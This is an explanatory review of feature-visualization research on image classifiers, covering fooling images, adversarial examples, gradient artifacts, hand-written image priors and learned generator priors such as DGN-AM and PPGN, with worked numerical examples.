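| ImageNet, indirect encoding | 5,000 | 88.11 |
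| All ImageNet validation photographs | – | 60.3 |
| Correctly classified validation photographs | – | 86.7 |

Direct encoding failed for most ImageNet classes, but for 45 of them it produced images that looked like television static and that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence. The indirectly encoded images were regular patterns, and the network was about as confident in them as in correctly classified photographs. Viewers would not have guessed the classes, but they could often see a connection once they knew the label. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explained that evolution only has to produce the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything typical of it.

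They also repeated the Oxford procedure with some changes, including maximizing the probability instead of the score. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99 percent. The results were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognizable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6 percent. High confidence therefore does not show whether a person can recognize an image.

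Retraining helped only partly. The group added 9,000 fooling images to the ImageNet training set as an extra class, and the network's median confidence in newly evolved images dropped from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the extra class, so it had learned to detect the style of the encoding. On MNIST, evolution still found new fooling images after fifteen rounds of retraining.

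### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already fooled networks with images that people could still recognize. They started from a photograph that the network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values within their normal range. They called the results adversarial examples. They got AlexNet to label a variety of photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change people can hardly see. They also fooled a car classifier that they had built on top of the 2012 cat network.

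The direction of a change to an image matters much more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as strong left roughly half of the digits correctly classified.

Adversarial examples and fooling images come from nearly the same search. Nguyen and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey that activation maximization easily produces an adversarial example when it starts from a photograph, and often produces a fooling image when it starts from noise. If an imperceptible change to a photograph is enough to make a network label it "ostrich", a search can reach a high ostrich score without producing an image that looks like an ostrich.

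*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this sensitivity to linearity. Suppose a linear unit has n inputs and weights with an average absolute value of m, and each input can change by at most ε. The change that increases the activation most adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative weight. This increases the activation by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same.

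For example, take a linear unit that receives all 154,587 values of a 227-by-227 colour image. If m and ε are both 0.01, the activation rises by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the changes had random signs and all the weights were the same size, most of the effects would cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.04. If 1,000 classes start with equal scores, raising one score by 15 is enough to lift that class's probability from 0.1 to 99.97 percent.

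A deep rectified network behaves linearly as long as no unit switches on or off. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether deep networks are linear enough for a single gradient step to mislead them. They changed every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4 percent of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes. When they varied ε for one digit, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

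The same reasoning applies to fooling images. Far from the training data, a linear score can become very large, so an arbitrary input may get a confident label. When Goodfellow's group gave the MNIST network 10,000 images of random noise, the network assigned a probability above 50 percent to some digit for 98.35 percent of them. A network of units that respond only near a stored template did so for none of them, although such networks generalize poorly.

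These results support the linear account but do not prove it. Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among normal images. The straight lines in the later experiment are evidence against this, but they come from a small network trained on digits. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) still described a wide range of conjectures about why adversarial examples exist.

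### Where the fine patterns come from

Linearity explains why a small change can have a large effect, but not why optimized images are full of fine texture. The gradient's path through the network may partly explain the texture.

The backward pass adds up signals where filter patches overlap, and a stride of more than one pixel can make the overlap uneven. Suppose filters three pixels wide move along a row in steps of two, with all weights and signals equal to 1. Three filter positions cover seven pixels, which receive 1 1 2 1 2 1 1. The gradient alternates between pixels even though the image has no such pattern. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others, which creates a checkerboard pattern. In AlexNet's first layer, a pixel away from the image border lies in nine, six or four patches, depending on its position. Trained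 weights can reduce the imbalance or make it worse.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, reported evidence that strides have this effect in practice. They looked at image generators that learn from the gradients of a second network. The generated images showed strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when that network's first layer had a stride of two, but only very mild patterns when the stride was one. They also ran DeepDream, a Google program that changes an image to increase the activity of a whole layer. The artifacts were severe when the network always processed the image at the same position, and weaker when the position changed at every step. A pattern tied to the grid of filter positions should weaken in this way, because shifting the image makes the peaks fall on different pixels.

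The article attributes other, less regular patterns to max pooling, which makes the gradient patchy by passing it only to the largest value in each pooling window. It does not test this explanation separately.

In the supplement to their 2015 paper, Yosinski and colleagues propose a different cause, which would operate even without strides or pooling. Averaged over the ImageNet validation photographs, the five first-layer edge filters with the coarsest stripes had a mean activation of 90, while the five with the finest stripes had a mean of 5.4. Coarse patterns are generally stronger in natural images. To use both kinds of filter, a second-layer unit may need larger weights for the fine ones. For a typical contribution of 9 from each, for example, it would need a weight of 0.1 for a coarse filter and about 1.7 for a fine one. Raising the fine filter's activation by 1 would then increase the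 unit's activation about 17 times as much as raising the coarse filter's by 1, so the gradient would favour fine detail. The group called this a tentative hypothesis and did not report measurements of the second-layer weights.

A checkerboard would reveal little about what the network learned, because it reflects the spacing of the filters, which a designer chose. If fine detail dominates because of the weights, it does reflect training, but the image exaggerates it, as fine detail contributes no more than coarse detail does in ordinary photographs.

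### Artifact or true response?

Some researchers regard the patterns as artifacts of the search. Others take them as a true picture of what the network responds to.

How the images look clearly depends on the search method. For the same ImageNet network, the direct encoding produced static, the indirect encoding produced regular designs, and gradient ascent produced a third kind of image. The network gave all three kinds very high confidence for at least some classes. Goodfellow and colleagues could make fooling images for a network trained on small colour photographs by taking one gradient step from random noise, and concluded that the rich geometry of the evolved images came from the search procedure. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for repeated parts. A search that changes pixels one by one can easily add another patch of shiny green skin, but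 it can't easily coordinate the pixels to form a whole bell pepper.

A search can only find responses that the network already has, since the high confidence comes from an ordinary forward pass. Some of the patterns also fool other networks. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of their ImageNet network from different random weights, the copies gave the same top label to 64 percent of the indirectly encoded fooling images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was still 17 to 21 percent, far above the roughly 0.1 percent expected from random guessing. This agreement suggests that the images contain features that networks tend to learn from ImageNet.

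The clearest evidence that a model can truly respond to an unrecognizable pattern comes from a linear classifier that Goodfellow's group trained to distinguish threes from sevens, with an error rate of 1.6 percent. The model is so simple that one can compute exactly, without a search, which small change to the pixels has the greatest effect. To a person, that change looked unrelated to threes or sevens, but at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate to 99 percent. The group also found that training a network on adversarial examples lowered its error rate on new ones from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and made its weights more localized and easier to interpret.

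It is harder to decide whether the repeated parts reflect what the network responds to. When Nguyen's group removed extra copies of a repeated element from their evolved images, the network's confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the copies were not just a by-product of an encoding that favours repetition. The group argued that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should give a lower confidence to an image with many pairs of fox ears, and concluded that networks tend to learn parts instead.

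Yosinski and colleagues later found evidence against the stronger version of this conclusion. Using simple constraints such as blurring, they produced images of beetles whose structure extended over more than 100 pixels. Blurring contains no information about beetles, so the arrangement must have come from the network. They selected these images for being interpretable, so the images are poor evidence of how often this happens. But even a few show that the network had learned more than separate parts. They suggested that the earlier constraints "may simply have been too weak" to reveal this.

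A class unit can thus respond to the overall shape of a beetle and also give a high score to an image without that shape. An unconstrained search finds whichever pattern raises the score most easily. That pattern is useful for studying how the network can fail, but it is a poor guide to what activates the unit in photographs, where such patterns hardly ever occur.

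## How did hand-written image priors make the images recognizable?

An image prior is a constraint that pushes an optimized image to look more like a natural one. The Montreal and Oxford procedures already used a weak prior, a limit on the image's overall strength. Between 2014 and 2016, groups at Oxford, Cornell and Wyoming added priors that also govern how neighbouring pixels relate. They wrote these rules by hand instead of learning them from photographs.

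### Rebuilding a photograph from one layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to reconstruct a photograph from the activations of a single layer, which they called the layer's code. If Φ(x) is the code of an image x and Φ₀ is the code of the photograph, they looked for the image that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

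The first term measures the mismatch between the codes, and the other two are priors. The search starts from random noise and uses no switches or masks from the photograph, so any detail in the result must come from the code or the priors. Much of the detail in a deconvnet picture, by contrast, comes from the switches.

R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the average training image. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, so this term restrains extreme pixels and hardly affects the rest. R₂ is the total variation, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours to the right and below:

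R₂(x) = Σ ([x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)]² + [x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)]²)^(β/2)

For a single row of pixels, this is the sum of the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power β.

| Row of five pixels | Penalty, β = 1 | Penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual change: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fine stripes: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both versions penalize fine stripes heavily. With β = 1, the penalty for a sharp edge is no larger than for a gradual change, so edges can survive. But this version produced "spikes", isolated dots at the positions where the network samples the image. A dot gives the right value at such a position with little penalty, because the penalty grows with the length of a shape's outline. The penalty is about 3.4 for one pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros, and about 11.4 for a square of 3 by 3 such pixels. Setting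 β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges, because gradual changes are then penalized less than sharp ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 for their experiments. The penalty is then a quadratic norm, which in effect penalizes fine detail. It is no longer total variation in the strict sense, as they noted in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015).

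The 2014 study inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet validation photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognizable but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers showed arrangements of similar parts, such as several flamingos of different sizes in place of one. The table shows the average error for three weights of the smoothness penalty. The error is the distance between the codes of the photograph and its reconstruction, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two test photographs.

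| Layer | Weak penalty (0.5) | Medium (5) | Strong (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolutional | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Class scores | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Mahendran and Vedaldi used the strong penalty from the fifth convolutional layer upwards, although the weak one matched the codes better. They chose the penalty by eye because the method was meant to produce visually meaningful images. With a much lower penalty, the codes still matched very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Natural-looking and unnatural images can therefore have almost the same code, and the prior determines which kind the search returns.

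The 2015 paper tested whether the prior makes reconstructions easier to understand. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research saw pairs of reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer, made with no prior, a weak prior or a strong one, and picked the image that was easier to understand. For all four layers tested, they preferred at least a weak prior to none, and for very deep layers they clearly favoured the strong one. Since they judged only ease of understanding, their votes are not evidence that the preferred image represents the layer better.

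Each reconstruction takes hundreds of gradient steps. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a second network to turn a code into an image in a single pass of about 5 milliseconds. This network learned its prior from the training images.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also applied their hand-written priors to single units. They added jitter, a small random shift of the image before each step, which they took from Google's DeepDream work. Jitter made the shapes for the "tree frog" unit larger and crisper. They chose not to hand-pick units that were easy to interpret, and many of their pictures from the third to fifth convolutional layers had no clear meaning. A prior can make an image look smoother and more natural without making the unit's role obvious.

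### Four operators

Yosinski and colleagues built their priors into the update itself:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Each round takes a gradient step and then applies an operator, r, that makes the image slightly more regular. The operator can be any change to the image, such as setting some pixels to zero, whereas a penalty must have a gradient. The group tried four operators, each meant to correct a particular fault in the images.

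**L2 decay** multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ after each gradient step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. If the gradient g stayed the same, the image would stop growing at x = ηg(1 − θ)/θ. With θ = 0.3, this is 2.3 times the size of one gradient step, ηg, but with θ = 0.0001 it is 9,999 times.

**Gaussian blur** suppresses fine patterns by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If the blur's width (standard deviation) is one pixel, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep about 1 percent of their strength, those that repeat every four keep 29 percent, and those that repeat every ten keep 82 percent. A fine pattern can therefore remain only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Because blurring takes more computation than the other operators, the group applied it only every few steps.

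Even a smooth image with moderate pixel values usually has some pattern everywhere, because changing almost any pixel can raise the activation a little. **Clipping by norm** removes the faint parts by setting the pixels whose red, green and blue values have the smallest norms to zero, which here represents the average training image.

**Clipping by contribution** removes the pixels that matter least to the activation instead of the faintest ones. Measuring a pixel's contribution exactly requires setting it to zero and running the network again, which would take 51,529 runs per step for a 227-by-227 image. The group approximated the contribution by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient and taking the absolute value of the sum. A pixel with values (2, −1, 0) and gradient (3, 1, 5) has an estimated contribution of |6 − 1 + 0| = 5. The largest gradient has no effect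 here because the third colour value is already zero.

Each operator helped on its own, but too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. The group tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images and kept four combinations that complemented each other.

| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width (every four steps) | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution |
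|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.5 | 50% | none |
| B | 30% | none | 20% | none |
| C | 0.01% | 1.0 | none | none |
| D | none | 0.5 | none | 90% |

For the "gorilla" unit, setting A showed a few important regions, B showed fine detail and C showed coarser patterns. The group considered C the best single setting and used it for most of the paper's class images and all its images of hidden units. Setting C has no clipping and almost no decay, so the smoothness of the best-known images comes almost entirely from the blur.

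Yosinski and colleagues reported that a viewer could nearly always guess the class from a set of these images, but they did not test this on people who didn't know the labels. They also chose settings that gave recognizable results, so they would have rejected a setting that represented the units more faithfully but produced unrecognizable images. They hand-picked many of the paper's examples too, although the supplement shows one image for every channel in the five convolutional layers, all made with setting C.

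### Several views of the same channel

The group released software called the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which combines optimized images with other kinds of evidence. It runs a network on a photograph or live webcam video and displays a whole layer at once. For the fifth layer, this is a grid of 256 small greyscale pictures, one for each channel. When the user selects a channel, the toolbox shows:

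- the channel's 13 by 13 activations for the current input
- a deconvnet projection from the channel onto that input
- nine optimized images
- the nine training image patches that excite the channel most
- deconvnet projections for those nine patches

Live video lets the user test a guess immediately by moving, covering or combining objects in front of the camera. For example, the fifth-layer channel conv5_151 responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, but its top nine patches all show human faces, so a researcher who looked only at those would probably call it a human face detector. In the toolbox, it also kept responding to faces when their size, pose or lighting changed.

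Channel conv5_2, which responded to dog faces and to flowers on a blanket, shows why optimized images are also useful. Deconvnet projections of its top nine patches couldn't have revealed the flowers, because those patches contain none. Yosinski and colleagues could partly see flowers in the optimized images, but a viewer who hadn't seen the blanket might not have recognized them. The optimized images are therefore more convincing here as confirmation of the response to flowers than as a way to discover it.

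The views sometimes agree. For a third channel, conv5_111, the optimized images show catlike fur and ears, the top nine patches are all of cats, and the channel responded strongly to a cat in a new image.

The toolbox also showed that webcam noise alone often changed the class probabilities when no ImageNet object was in view. The two layers below them were similarly sensitive, but many detectors in the fifth layer were much steadier. Picturing these detectors may therefore be more informative than watching the network's final output.

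### A separate start for each kind of image

A unit with several facets poses a problem that smoothing can't solve. If one part of the image starts to develop a red pepper and another part a green one, the result may mix the two. That is why Nguyen and colleagues started a separate search from the average of each group of similar photographs, a method they called multifaceted feature visualization. For a class unit, they formed the groups as follows:

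1. Run the training images of the class through the network and record each image's 4,096 activations in the seventh layer.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
3. Use t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to arrange the images on a plane.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means.

For a hidden unit, the group clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Each average combines the 15 images nearest the centre of a cluster. The group chose 15 after also trying 1, 50, 100 and 200.

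The averages are blurry, but they carry information from the photographs into the optimized image. Earlier methods gave nearly the same background colours for every class, whereas these images had blue skies or underwater scenes where appropriate. In one experiment, the group first produced a milk can without relevant surroundings. When they started instead from an average of 15 milk can photographs, which contained a blurred brown surface, they got a milk can on a table. Because the brown area came from the photographs, the table is weak evidence that the "milk can" unit responds to tables.

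The group thought the averages might help by supplying a general layout of colours, or by containing faint copies of the 15 photographs, one of which the search recovers. The results fit the first explanation somewhat better, because the final images often did not follow the outlines in the averages. For example, a cheeseburger and a milk can came out smaller than the averages suggested. The group did not regard this as conclusive.

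The researcher also chooses how many facets the method shows. The method makes ten clusters and so produces ten images, however many facets the unit has. The clusters reflect similarity in a whole layer, not differences in how the chosen unit responds. The paper does not compare the activations of the ten images, so it does not show which facets activate the unit most strongly.

Sometimes the unit affects the result more than the starting image does. The "ostrich" unit also responds to some images of other animals, and one of its clusters consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The search that started from the average of that cluster's images still produced ostriches. Since the average contained none, the ostriches must reflect what the unit responds to.

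A sixth-layer unit was harder to interpret. The dataset images that activated it most strongly included turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Its optimized images were less varied, and searches that started from an average of faces and from an average of vehicles both led to something like a turtle with goggles. The unit might respond to underwater scenes, to round outlines that resemble goggles, or to something that makes sense only in combination with other units. Nguyen and colleagues tried deconvnet projections and another method that highlights relevant pixels, but could not decide between these explanations.

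### What the priors leave out

A hand-written prior can't supply a feature that its rules don't contain. For example, large green areas appeared in some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions. Their smoothness penalty treats all three colours equally, so they concluded that the green probably came from the network. But a feature may be missing from an optimized image either because the unit doesn't respond to it or because the prior removed it.

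Of the hand-written priors, decay and limits on pixel values probably distort the pattern least. They mainly reduce contrast, and for a linear unit a fixed amount of decay changes only the pattern's strength.

Blur is riskier because a unit may depend on fine texture. If second-layer units have larger weights for fine edge filters, as Yosinski and colleagues suspected, a strong blur removes input that the network normally uses. One could test whether a particular unit depends on fine texture by blurring the photographs that activate it most. If its activation fell sharply, an image optimized with blur would be missing detail important to that unit. None of these papers reports such a test.

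Clipping can hide features that cover a large area. Suppose in every ten pixels, one contributes 5 to the activation and the other nine contribute 1 each. Setting D would keep the strong pixel and discard the other nine, which supply 64 percent of the total. Discarding weak pixels helps against fooling patterns, where many tiny changes add up. But a channel that responds to grass or water may also rely on many weak contributions, and clipping could leave only a few blades or ripples.

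Smoothness priors do little to prevent repeated objects. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that these priors match only the local statistics of natural images, and that a picture with six pepper fragments can be as smooth as one with a whole pepper. To reduce the repetition, Nguyen and colleagues added a bias towards the centre in the 2016 paper. They smoothed the image so strongly that it usually contained a single blurred object, then enlarged it in stages, reduced the smoothing and concentrated the updates on the middle. The results had far fewer repeated parts, though not always a single object.

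Such an image looks more like a typical ImageNet photograph, but it leaves out something the network responds to. In the group's 2014 experiments, removing extra copies from fooling images often lowered the network's confidence slightly. So the single milk can is probably closer to what excites the unit in photographs, but an image with several cans may excite it more.

A prior and a starting image can pull the search far from its goal, as they did for the "grocery store" unit. Two of its optimized images resembled rows of fruit, and the network ranked "custard apple" and "fig" as their top labels, with "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues noted that a search without priors would surely have made "grocery store" the top label. They interpreted the fruit as a real facet of the unit, which is plausible because many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of produce. But the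 images don't show what makes the network choose "grocery store" over "fig", because the prior and the starting image kept the search close to pictures of fruit.

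## What does a learned image generator add, and what does it hide?

Hand-written priors can make an image smooth, but no simple rule describes how the parts of a bus or a bell pepper fit together. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced such rules with a generator, a network trained on ImageNet photographs to turn a list of numbers into a picture. They searched for the list whose picture most strongly activated a chosen unit. This method, deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), produced images that looked far more lifelike than earlier ones, but using a generator also made it harder to tell which parts of an image matter to the unit and which come only from the generator.

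### Training a network to draw

The generator learns to reverse part of a classifier. The researchers run a photograph x through CaffeNet, the close copy of AlexNet used in much of this work, as far as its sixth layer. The 4,096 activations there form a code, and the generator has to turn this code into an image x̂ that resembles the photograph. Training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the sum of three errors:

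‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖² − log D(x̂)

The first error compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares the activations C that they produce in CaffeNet's fifth layer, after pooling. The third, adversarial error uses another network, the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. This error is small when D assigns the generated image a high probability. The discriminator trains at the same time as the generator, so it becomes better at distinguishing generated images from photographs as the generator improves.

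Pixel error alone favours blur. Suppose a bright line is equally likely to fall on either of two neighbouring pixels, giving (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the code is the same in both cases. Drawing (0.5, 0.5) always gives a squared error of 0.5. Drawing (1, 0) gives an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1, so the grey smear has the lower error. A discriminator can learn to reject such smears because photographs seldom contain them. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, confirmed that images became blurrier when they left out the adversarial error. But if the code doesn't record where the line was, the position of a sharp line in the generated image comes from the generator.

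### Searching codes instead of pixels

After training, the researchers freeze the generator and feed its output into the network they want to study. If G(y) is the image for the code y and a is the activation of the chosen unit, they look for the code that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random code and generate its image.
2. Run the image through the network under study and record the unit's activation.
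3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the code, going back through both networks.
4. Move the code a small step along this gradient and shrink it slightly.
5. Clip each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of validation photographs.
6. Generate the new image and repeat from step 2.

The clipping keeps the code within a range that photographs produce, and it improved the images substantially.

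A code has 4,096 numbers, while a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587, about 38 times as many. The generator can therefore reach only a small part of the space of possible images. If the matrix J lists how much each pixel changes with each number in the code, and g is the activation's gradient with respect to the pixels, a gradient step of size η on the code changes the image by about ηJJᵀg, instead of the ηg that a step directly on the pixels would give.

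A simple generator might have one code value and always set both of its two pixels to that value. If the pixel gradient g is (3, −1), a pixel search would brighten the first pixel and darken the second, but a code search with step size η brightens both by 2η. If g is (1, −1), the code search changes neither pixel, even though the unit would respond to a bright pixel beside a dark one. A generator blocks fooling patterns in the same way, because no code can produce all their pixel changes together. It would also block a fine texture that the unit relies on in photographs if the generator had not learned to draw that texture.

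Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that reverse different layers of CaffeNet. Codes from the third and fifth layers, which are convolutional, produced repeated fragments. Codes from the sixth and seventh, which are fully connected, produced coherent objects, and the sixth layer worked best. They argue that a convolutional activation describes only a small region, so the search has to adjust each region without shared information about whether the picture contains one robin or four. Activations in a fully connected layer depend on the whole image. Code size may also matter, since CaffeNet's fifth layer has more than ten times as many activations as its sixth.

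The resulting class images included a single table lamp with its shade and base, and birds with detailed plumage. The group concluded that the classifier's output units capture much overall structure, although their 2014 fooling work had suggested that such networks often learn only distinctive parts. To check whether the method had memorized photographs, they retrieved the closest training photograph of the same class for sample images, measured by pixels and by the activations in each of the eight layers, and found no sign that it had. A generator could still combine details from many photographs without copying any one of them.

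The group chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was, so a more lifelike image is not necessarily a better stimulus.

### Using one generator for other networks

Training a new generator for every network would take a lot of computation, so the group tested the CaffeNet generator on networks that differed from CaffeNet in training data, architecture or both.

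| Network under study | What it classifies | Quality of the images |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Best |
| AlexNet | 205 types of place | Good |
| Modified CaffeNet | 101 human activities, from video frames | Recognizable but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet, 22 layers | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Worse |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Worse still |

The result for places is encouraging because the generator could draw ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas after training only on ImageNet. Changing the target network's architecture hurt the images more than changing its training photographs. The group suspected that the generator works better on networks similar to the one it learned to reverse. But the two ImageNet networks that gave worse images are also much deeper than CaffeNet, which may weaken the gradient before it reaches the code.

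In either case, the pictures are a poor basis for comparing networks. ResNet's five best guesses included the right label for 93.3 percent of photographs, so its blurrier pictures are weak evidence that it had learned blurrier features. Nguyen and colleagues called building a generator that works equally well for different architectures an important open challenge.

Researchers also used the learned generator to picture hidden units throughout CaffeNet. The images often pointed to the same feature as those from multifaceted feature visualization, and had more natural colours and textures. But faces of people and other animals came out badly, which is a serious gap because channels that respond to faces are among the most studied in these networks.

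For the network that classifies places, the group could compare their generated images with labels based on real photographs. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had covered parts of photographs to find the regions that excited each unit, then asked people what those regions had in common. The generated images supported the same descriptions. For a unit labelled as responding to television screens, they also showed people on television, which the label did not mention.

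### Sampling instead of maximizing

DGN-AM produces little variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all searches from different random codes ended in a close-up of the plant against a green background. The nine photographs that activated the unit most looked much the same, but other photographs of cardoons were far more varied.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues tried to draw a varied sample of images for each class instead of finding the single best one. They called their models Plug and Play Generative Networks, or PPGNs, because a researcher can keep the generator and plug in a different network to determine what it draws. The method starts from the factorization

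p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

where p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images and p(y | x) is the probability that the network under study assigns to class y. For a fixed class, images should appear in proportion to this product.

The handwritten 3 and the lone stroke from the Montreal section show the effect of the extra factor, p(x). Activation maximization picked the stroke, but multiplying by p(x) gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the 3 and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the stroke, so the 3 now scores higher. The images become more typical partly because p(x) favors typical images, regardless of how the unit responds to them.

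Each step of the search is

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The first added term, the prior, is weighted by ε₁ and moves the image towards a more typical photograph of any kind. The condition term, weighted by ε₂, moves it towards the chosen class. The last term is random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which helps the search reach other kinds of image. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives activation maximization without a prior, which leads to fooling images. L2 decay corresponds to a very simple prior, a normal distribution around the average image.

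The condition term uses the logarithm of the class probability, which removes the factor P_c from the gradient. That factor makes the first steps very small when the probability itself is maximized. Nguyen and colleagues found that the logarithm worked well. This supports the idea that the small factor, rather than the influence of other classes, spoiled the Oxford group's attempt to maximize probabilities.

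Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but each step needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder can estimate that. If R(x) is the autoencoder's restored version of x, and σ² is the variance of the noise it learned to remove, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

Restoring an image moves it towards more probable images, so the direction of the correction shows where probability increases. Suppose the "images" are single numbers that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 2, the true gradient of the log probability is −2. An ideal autoencoder trained on noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 restores 2 to about 1.9802. The formula divides this change of −0.0198 by σ², or 0.01, which gives about −1.98.

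When the group applied this directly to pixels, the images grew blurry and barely changed over hundreds of steps, so they searched the generator's codes instead. Adding a separate denoising autoencoder for the codes made little difference to the pictures. The most successful version reused networks they already had. The generator turns a code into an image, and CaffeNet turns that image into a new code, which is used as the restored version of the original code.

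This version departs from the theory. Its generator was trained without added noise, so the gradient formula does not strictly apply, and the best images came with ε₃ set to 10⁻¹⁷, which is practically no noise. Its images were more varied than DGN-AM's because of the pull towards the restored code. For "volcano", it produced dormant and erupting mountains, with one peak or two, above forests or glaciers, at different times of day.

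The group compared this variety with DGN-AM's only by eye, but measured it against that of real photographs. Generated images of the same class had an average similarity score of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for ImageNet photographs; lower scores mean more variety. A separate classifier from Google recognized the intended class in 59.6 percent of the generated images and 76.1 percent of the photographs.

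PPGNs can also picture hidden units. For a fifth-layer channel known to detect faces, they generated human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses with windows like eye sockets. Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing a face detector on houses, but a few photographs of such houses would be enough to check whether they activate the channel.

However, the variety depends heavily on ε₁. When the group set it to zero for the "planetarium" class, the search stayed at one image. With small values, the search moved from one planetarium to another, and with large values it moved away from planetariums to generic images. The researcher therefore partly chooses the range of images a viewer sees.

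### Whose realism is it?

The main objection to both methods is that the generator may add realistic detail that doesn't affect the unit's activation. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, because a feature in the picture may come from the prior, the network under study or both. Google's 2017 article on feature visualization raised the same doubt about learned priors.

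The synthesized "lawn mower" image contained grass. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argued that grass in a synthesized image is stronger evidence that the unit responds to grass than grass in a photograph would be. But the generator learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so a code that produces a mower may also produce grass even if the grass doesn't raise the activation. Covering the grass and measuring the activation again would help show whether the grass raises it in this image.

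The group replied mainly with an experiment on unnatural training images. They trained three networks with the CaffeNet architecture, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered copies. They randomly rearranged the quarters of each copy for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then used the same generator to picture the units for both sets of classes.

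The units for ordinary classes generally gave coherent, sharp images with natural colours, while those for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. The generator was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the units. The generator can evidently produce unnatural images when such images strongly activate a unit, and the group concluded that structure, colour and sharpness do not come only from the prior.

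However, each network in this experiment had to distinguish an ordinary bird from a cut-up one, so both units had to respond more strongly to one version than the other. The objection concerns units whose response doesn't depend on arrangement. If a unit responded equally to a whole pepper and a cut-up one, a generator trained on photographs would probably still draw the whole pepper. The group could have tested this by putting ordinary and cut-up images in the same class, but the paper reports no such test. If the images generated for that class's unit showed only whole objects, the wholeness would come from the generator.

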